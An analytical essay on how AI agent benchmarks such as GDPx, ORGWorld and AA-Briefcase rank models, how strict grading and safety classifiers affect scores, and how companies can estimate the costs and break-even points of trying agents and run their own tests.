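Thirteen of the 18 models solved less than 20% of the workdays in ORGWorld, so it separates the leaders from the rest much more sharply than GDPx does. Strict grading can turn small differences in reliability into large differences in score. If solving a workday meant meeting 20 independent requirements, an agent that met each one 98% of the time would solve 67% of workdays, and one that met each 92% of the time would solve 19%. A reader who saw only those scores might think the weaker agent was bad at most of the job.

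Tests also score repeated attempts differently. GDPx averages three attempts, while AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test from Artificial Analysis, gives credit for a task only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 80 under the GDPx rule and 33 under the AA-AnalystAgent rule.

### Tasks that a safety classifier blocks

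Safety classifiers stop some models from attempting GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment, so a low score in those fields does not necessarily mean low ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how a model's score can depend on the safeguards around it. The model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the document. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers face, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. For customers, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests. Opus 5.5's score on security tasks could therefore rise when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, with no change to the model.

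Meta's Muse Wonder Full led the cybersecurity domain when GDPx launched. Kan and colleagues call it the best "available" cyber model. "Available" matters because a security engineer with ordinary access may well get more from Muse than from Opus 5.5 or Astra, even if those two are more capable without their filters.

### The two alternative rankings

SemiAnalysis published an alternative ranking with each of its GDPx reports to show what happens without the three affected domains:

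| | 2 November | 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Domains left out | Cybersecurity, biology, alignment | Cybersecurity, biology, alignment |
| Grading in law and finance | Binary | Partial |
| First in the main ranking | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| First in the alternative ranking | GPT-6 Astra | An OpenAI model |

On 2 November, leaving out three of the 11 domains moved GPT-6 Astra from third place to first and put GPT-6.1 Sol above Carbon. Opus 5.5 averaged 12.0 across all 11 domains, so its scores add up to 132, while Astra's add up to about 106. For Astra to overtake it on the other eight, Opus 5.5 must have scored at least 26 more points than Astra in the three omitted domains, or about nine per domain on average. By the same calculation, Carbon must have beaten Sol in those three domains by an average of at least nine points each.

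Kan and colleagues list both Opus 5.5 and Astra among the models whose overall scores the classifiers lowered. These figures suggest that the classifiers lowered Astra's score considerably more, unless Astra is worse in those fields. OpenAI's 100% on ExploitBench makes that second explanation less plausible for cybersecurity, though ExploitBench is a different test and OpenAI may have run it without the usual filters.

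Meta probably moved in the opposite direction. In the main ranking, Muse Wonder Full was only 0.6 points behind Astra. But in the paragraph after the alternative ranking, Kan and colleagues describe Meta as "meaningfully behind" OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have had that ranking in mind, since it would have left out Muse's best domain.

The ranking of 26 November is harder to interpret because SemiAnalysis changed two things at once. Kan and colleagues switched law and finance to partial grading to get more information from tasks that almost no model completes. These two domains make up a quarter of the eight-domain score. A model that met half the requirements of every legal and financial task, without finishing any of them, would gain 12.5 points from the switch, more than Opus 5.5's score in the main ranking. Anyone who compares the two alternative rankings could easily mistake the effect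 of the new grading rule for progress. SemiAnalysis could have avoided this by also showing the eight-domain scores under the old rule.

OpenAI led both rankings on 26 November, but at the start of the month Anthropic led one and OpenAI led the other.

### Which ranking to use

Kan and colleagues think that either version could be the "correct" leaderboard. The case for the main ranking is that classifiers make a model less useful in cybersecurity and biology. A biologist whose requests keep getting blocked gains nothing from the model's hidden ability. The case for the alternative is that a refusal on safety grounds has little to do with intelligence, so counting it as a failure is unfair.

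The alternative is also better for tracking how dangerous models are becoming. If testers count a blocked request as a failure, a model with strong abilities in biology and a strict filter looks the same as a model with no such abilities. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the filter failed needs to tell them apart. But an alternative ranking that drops the three domains doesn't distinguish them either. That would take a test with the filters switched off, which outsiders can usually run only with the developer's help.

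The 2 November alternative has a practical advantage for most businesses, because a company that designs chips or trades securities has no reason to mark a model down for refusing biology tasks. But leaving out whole domains removes real differences in ability along with the effect of the filters. Carbon's lead in biology, for example, may reflect real skill as well as weaker classifiers.

If SemiAnalysis published the share of attempts that a classifier blocked in each domain, along with the score on the rest, readers could see whether a model with 5 points in biology failed the tasks or was blocked on most attempts. The score on the rest would be an imperfect correction, since the blocked tasks are probably not typical of the domain.

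### Disagreement between independent testers

SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis, neither of which develops the leading models, rank them differently. Artificial Analysis' own tests also produce different rankings:

| Model | Artificial Analysis' general index, 18 November | AA-Briefcase, early December | GDPx, 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd | 11th or lower | 1st |
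| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 5th | 6th |

The AA-Briefcase column counts each model once, at its best effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1,811. Sonnet ranked seventh on the first GDPx leaderboard. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, ranks ahead of Astra, the GDPx leader. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so chance cannot explain Astra's low rank.

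AA-Briefcase rewards some things that GDPx may not, such as presentation, which is one of its three components. Artificial Analysis found that Neon had the best presentation of any model, with a rating of 1,771 for presentation and 1,700 overall. In June, the models with the best presentation were also the ones that most often looked at their finished pages before submitting them. Claude Fable 5 did this 21 times per task on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 0.1 times. A model that rarely checks its pages could lose many points on AA-Briefcase, though this habit has little to do with its ability to solve a hard problem in materials science.

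The general index combines AA-Briefcase with eight other tests. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% of the weight each. When Carbon took first place in October, it led on four of the tests, according to Artificial Analysis. Those four cover difficult academic questions, scientific work in a terminal, factual knowledge, and tasks across several business applications, and they make up 45% of the index under the current weights. Carbon did not lead on AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%.

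A component that counts for 5% of the index may have decided first place. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Carbon did so 11% of the time, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so 50% of the time. If the weights were the same in October, Carbon gained almost two points on each of them from this component alone. Its overall lead was one point over Opus 5.5 and two over Astra, so Opus 5.5 would probably have been first without the component.

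A general index can reasonably reward a model for admitting ignorance, because a confident false statement can do a lot of damage in a report. But admitting ignorance won't help much with designing a circuit, so it isn't surprising that Carbon ranks first on the index and second on GDPx. Neon's drop from third on the index to sixth on GDPx likewise reflects what SemiAnalysis chose to test as much as it reflects the model.

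### How quickly a low score can rise

Low scores on hard tests sometimes rise quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects where judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

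Strict grading helps explain such a fast rise. If each project had ten independent requirements, an agent that met each one 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects. At 92%, it would complete 43%. Steady progress on individual requirements would barely change the score at first, then raise it sharply.

Progress on parts of a task does not always lead to a jump in completed tasks. On SWE-CoWork, Astra's share of passed tests rose by 16 points, but it completed no additional assignments. Whether GDPx scores in law and finance will jump soon depends on how close the models are to finishing those tasks. Pass-or-fail scores of zero cannot show how close they are, but the partial grades that SemiAnalysis calculated for its second alternative ranking could, especially if SemiAnalysis also published which requirements the models keep missing.

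## What the gap means for companies adopting AI agents

Commentators gave companies very different advice in 2026, and only some of it came from GDPx.

Le Fil IA gave the most cautious reading of GDPx, taking the low scores as a warning to companies thinking of handing whole processes to agents. Le Fil IA adds commentary to the articles it summarises, so the warning may be its own rather than The Decoder's.

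SemiAnalysis drew almost the opposite lesson from the same test. Kan and colleagues expect that the test's fields are where the strongest models will be worth their price. They don't spell out what this means for a company whose work is mostly routine, but it suggests that such a company should try a cheaper model and not worry much about GDPx.

Franzen gave more general advice when Google opened Carbon to the public. He suggested that teams use the introductory price to find out where it is worth using, counting retries and human corrections. He based his argument on prices and other benchmarks, such as Zapier's.

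Some of the advice predates GDPx. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, interviewed Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Sehwag said in June that agents could do "augmentation, but not automation". An agent might cut a 30-minute task to ten minutes, but a person should still review the result. Her evidence was the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent then scored 4.17%. By November Anthropic was reporting a score about ten times as high. Sehwag's advice that companies rely on existing proof rather than projections is sensible, but proof about agents can go out of date in five months.

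### Hard tests and ordinary work

Le Fil IA's warning is probably right, but GDPx is poor evidence for it, because nobody knows what share of an ordinary company's work is as hard as the tasks in GDPx. Tests of more routine work are a better guide. Fable 5.2 solved about 70% of the simulated workdays in ORGWorld, so a manager who handed over the whole job would have seen it fail on about three days in ten. On SWE-CoWork, the best coding agents finished fewer than 8% of their assignments.

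High scores in a launch chart don't show that an agent will succeed at a company's work. The DeepLearning.AI article *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study in which researchers matched examples from agent benchmarks to catalogues of work activities and skills. They found that the benchmarks mostly measured software engineering. Google's charts for Gemini 4 are somewhat broader, with rows for business applications and computer use, but little in them resembles the work of a company that handles insurance claims.

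Even a real improvement in a model may not help a company that already has a working agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Some kept several models because they had fitted their instructions, tools and tests to the behaviour of one model, and a newer one could break the agent. These teams had to do more work before a better model could improve their results.

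### When trying an agent first saves money

Whether an agent is useful depends on costs as well as on its success rate. Suppose that an attempt by an agent costs c, checking the result costs r, and having a person do the task costs h. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the task after all. Trying the agent first then costs c + r + (1 − p) × h on average. This is less than h when:

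p × h > c + r

Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per attempt on GDPx. If checking costs $50 (an assumption) and p is 0.12, trying Opus 5.5 first saves money only on tasks that would cost more than about $840 to give to a person. If p is 0.5, the threshold falls to about $200. The table gives the same threshold for other cases, with checking always at $50:

| Chance of success | Opus 5.5 at $51 | Carbon at $16 | Carbon at $32 |
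|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $842 | $550 | $683 |
| 25% | $404 | $264 | $328 |
| 50% | $202 | $132 | $164 |
| 80% | $126 | $83 | $103 |

The last column applies if the reported $16 reflects Carbon's introductory price, which, according to Franzen, Google planned to double after 30 November.

Using a GDPx score as p is only an illustration, because the score isn't a completion rate and a company's tasks will usually be easier than those in GDPx. They will often be shorter too, which would lower c.

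The same reasoning shows when a better but more expensive model is worth buying. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 cost $35 more per attempt than Carbon and scored 1.1 points higher. If that lead were a real difference in the chance of success, the extra $35 would be worth spending only on tasks worth more than about $3,200 (35 / 0.011). If Carbon cost $32 per attempt, the threshold would be about $1,700.

### The cost of checking

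The $50 for checking is a guess, but OpenAI has measured this cost. *GDPval*, the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, contains the same calculation in an appendix. On the 220 public tasks, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which would cost $361 at typical wages. An expert took 109 minutes to review a model's work, which would cost $86. With these figures, even an agent that cost nothing to run would have to succeed 24% of the time to save money, and one that cost $51 per attempt would have to succeed 38% of the time.

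Reviewing the model's work and redoing its failures removed most of the savings in OpenAI's results. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional when Patwardhan and colleagues counted only the price of using the model. When they included review and rework, trying GPT-5 first was 1.18 times cheaper, a saving of about 15%. GPT-4o, an older model, produced better work than the professional only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first raised the total cost by about 11%.

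These estimates are probably too pessimistic for many companies. They count an attempt as a success only if the judge preferred the model's work to the professional's, but an employer may be happy with work that is just as good. They also leave out the cost of checking the professional's work, though many companies check it. If that review also cost $86, the agent that costs $51 per attempt would break even at a success rate of 31% instead of 38%.

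The cost of checking is also the weak point in SemiAnalysis' argument about high returns. Suppose a chip-design task would cost $20,000 in engineers' time, and an agent has a 12% chance of doing it. If checking costs $50, each attempt saves about $2,300 on average, so even this low success rate is very profitable. But if checking costs 24% of the task's cost, as in GDPval, each attempt loses about $2,450 on average. A more valuable task doesn't help, because the cost of checking grows with it.

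SemiAnalysis' argument is therefore strongest for valuable tasks whose results a company can check with little effort. An engineer can run a chip design through a simulator, and a programmer can run a test suite. The argument is weaker for legal advice, where the reviewer may have to repeat much of the research to check the advice.

Letting the agent try again doesn't change this much. An agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, because some tasks are too hard for it. A second attempt may therefore not be worthwhile even when the first was, whereas it would be if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. OpenAI's estimate that unlimited retries would make GPT-5 cheaper than a professional by a factor of 1.63 doesn't account for the lower chance of success on retries, so it is probably too high.

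### Errors that nobody catches

The calculation also assumes that the person who checks the work finds every failure. Suppose instead that the checker catches a share q of the failures, and that each one that slips through costs L. Trying the agent first now saves money when:

h × (1 − (1 − p) × q) > c + r + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L

Suppose Opus 5.5 succeeds half the time and the checker catches 90% of its failures. One attempt in 20 then produces a bad result that nobody notices. If each undetected failure costs the company $2,000, the task has to be worth more than $365, up from about $200. If each costs $20,000, as a wrong clause in a contract easily could, the threshold is about $2,000.

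*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explains why employees may check the AI's work less than their employer would like. In one of its illustrative settings, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time, and the AI, unchecked, gets it right 65% of the time. If the worker delegates the task, catches every AI error and redoes the task when there is one, the success rate rises to 91%. The worker would have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors to match the original 75%.

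But the worker has to do the checking, while the employer bears much of the loss when the work is wrong. So a sensible worker may skip checks that the employer would pay for. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in people's ability to check can move them from careful checking to none at all. This result is mainly theoretical, and real employees also care about their reputation. Still, a company that expects staff to use agents should give them time for checking and count it as part of the job.

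*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts more generally that companies will come under pressure to use work that nobody has checked. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce experts and on feedback that can take a long time to arrive. OpenAI's figures fit the claim about costs. They imply that GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task, so review already made up about 99% of the cost of trying it.

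A company can reduce the cost of review by checking only the work most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Scale AI with 16 agent systems and 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. The method accepts answers above a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a person.

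A leaderboard of average scores doesn't show how much human review each model's answers need. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Reaching a reliability target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. On 1,000 cases, that is 96 more reviews for GPT-5.4, or $4,800 if each review costs $50.

The result covers only one kind of work and depends on assumptions about how well people review the answers. A target of 76% would also be far too low for most medical decisions. But the result shows that a buyer should ask how well an agent's confidence predicts its mistakes, and the buyer can't learn this from a GDPx score or Google's charts.

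### What companies do

Few companies seem to be handing whole processes over to agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had set the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and several teams said they had started with internal users because mistakes do less harm there.

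Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams also had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers for testing the agent. Instead, they compared versions of it in live use, asked users for feedback and watched for problems. In the survey, 74% relied on people to judge the agent's work, although only 31 respondents answered that question. Only 39% had compared the agent with the software or staff it was meant to help or replace, so most could not have filled in the cost formula above.

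The teams had reasons for this. Some customised the agent so heavily for each client that a single test would have been little use. Others worked in regulated fields without public data and spent months collecting and labelling examples. In insurance, a team might not learn of an agent's mistake until the company lost money or a patient's approval came late.

Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, before the models on the GDPx leaderboard existed, so agents may well work more independently now. They recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and don't present the percentages as estimates for all companies. The study covers only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so it can't show how many agent projects companies abandon.

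Companies are clearly spending more on agents, but the figures come from less careful sources. Quilici and colleagues write that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026, but they don't explain how they know. Dunham mentions a Salesforce survey in which 89% of 200 heads of human resources expected agents to help them move employees into new roles. This is weak evidence of what companies have done, because Salesforce sells agents and the survey measured expectations.

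### How a company can run its own test

Franzen's advice to try a model before relying on it is the best of the three main recommendations, but a casual trial can easily mislead. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent that a company was already using. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. After adjusting for such differences, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. A change in reviewers had hidden much of that improvement in the raw scores.

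A better trial starts with real tasks from the past year. The company should draw them at random, because the ones people remember tend to be unusual. The agent should get what the employee had at the start, including the vague email and the messy folder, since OpenAI found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context. Someone also has to remove the employee's finished work from any folder the agent can search.

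A company should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees an agent's results. Otherwise reviewers tend to forgive the mistakes of a model they like. Chatrath and colleagues suggest that the standard can cover the method as well as the answer, so that an agent fails if it reaches the right answer without looking at the necessary records.

The same people should review every model's work without knowing which model produced it. Mixing in some work by employees would provide the human comparison that GDPx lacks. Having two reviewers on at least some tasks would also help, because even OpenAI's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

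Fifty tasks are often enough for a first decision. If an agent passes 60% of them, its true success rate on similar work is probably between about 46% and 74%. That whole range is above a break-even point of 38%, so the company can go ahead. If the agent passes 44%, the range is roughly 30% to 58%, which includes the break-even point, so the company needs to test more tasks. A company choosing between two similar models will need many more than 50.

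Each agent should attempt every task about three times, but extra attempts don't replace testing on more tasks. The average result gives p for the cost formula, and the number of tasks the agent passes every time shows how closely people will have to supervise it.

For each attempt, the company should record:

- the cost of using the model, including retries
- the minutes that people spent checking and correcting the work
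- whether the model refused the task or a safety classifier blocked it
- any mistakes that came to light later.

Refusals need a separate column from wrong answers because the two have different remedies. A biotech firm whose requests keep getting blocked may need another supplier or special access, while one whose agent gives wrong answers may need better instructions. A refusal also takes up less staff time than a wrong answer that looks right, because nobody has to check it.

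Better instructions can improve an agent's results. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points with a prompt that told the model to check its work and look at the finished pages. A company should expect to make similar changes, using half of the tasks to develop them and keeping the other half for the final test. If it changes the agent again after seeing the final results, it needs new tasks for the next test.

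Companies also need to repeat the test. Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent's reliability shifted even between the changes its developers had logged, so a company that tests only when a new model arrives would miss some of these shifts. ORGWorld is open source, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, so a company without enough records to build a test could start from ORGWorld and replace the benchmark's handbook with its own.

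Testing one agent on 50 tasks, with three attempts at each, would cost about $15,000, at $51 per attempt and $50 to check each result. If the agent succeeded half the time on tasks that cost $361 to give to a person, it would save about $80 per task, and the company would recover the cost of the test after about 190 tasks. A company that does this kind of work only a few times a month would do better to skip the test and have someone check everything the agent produces.
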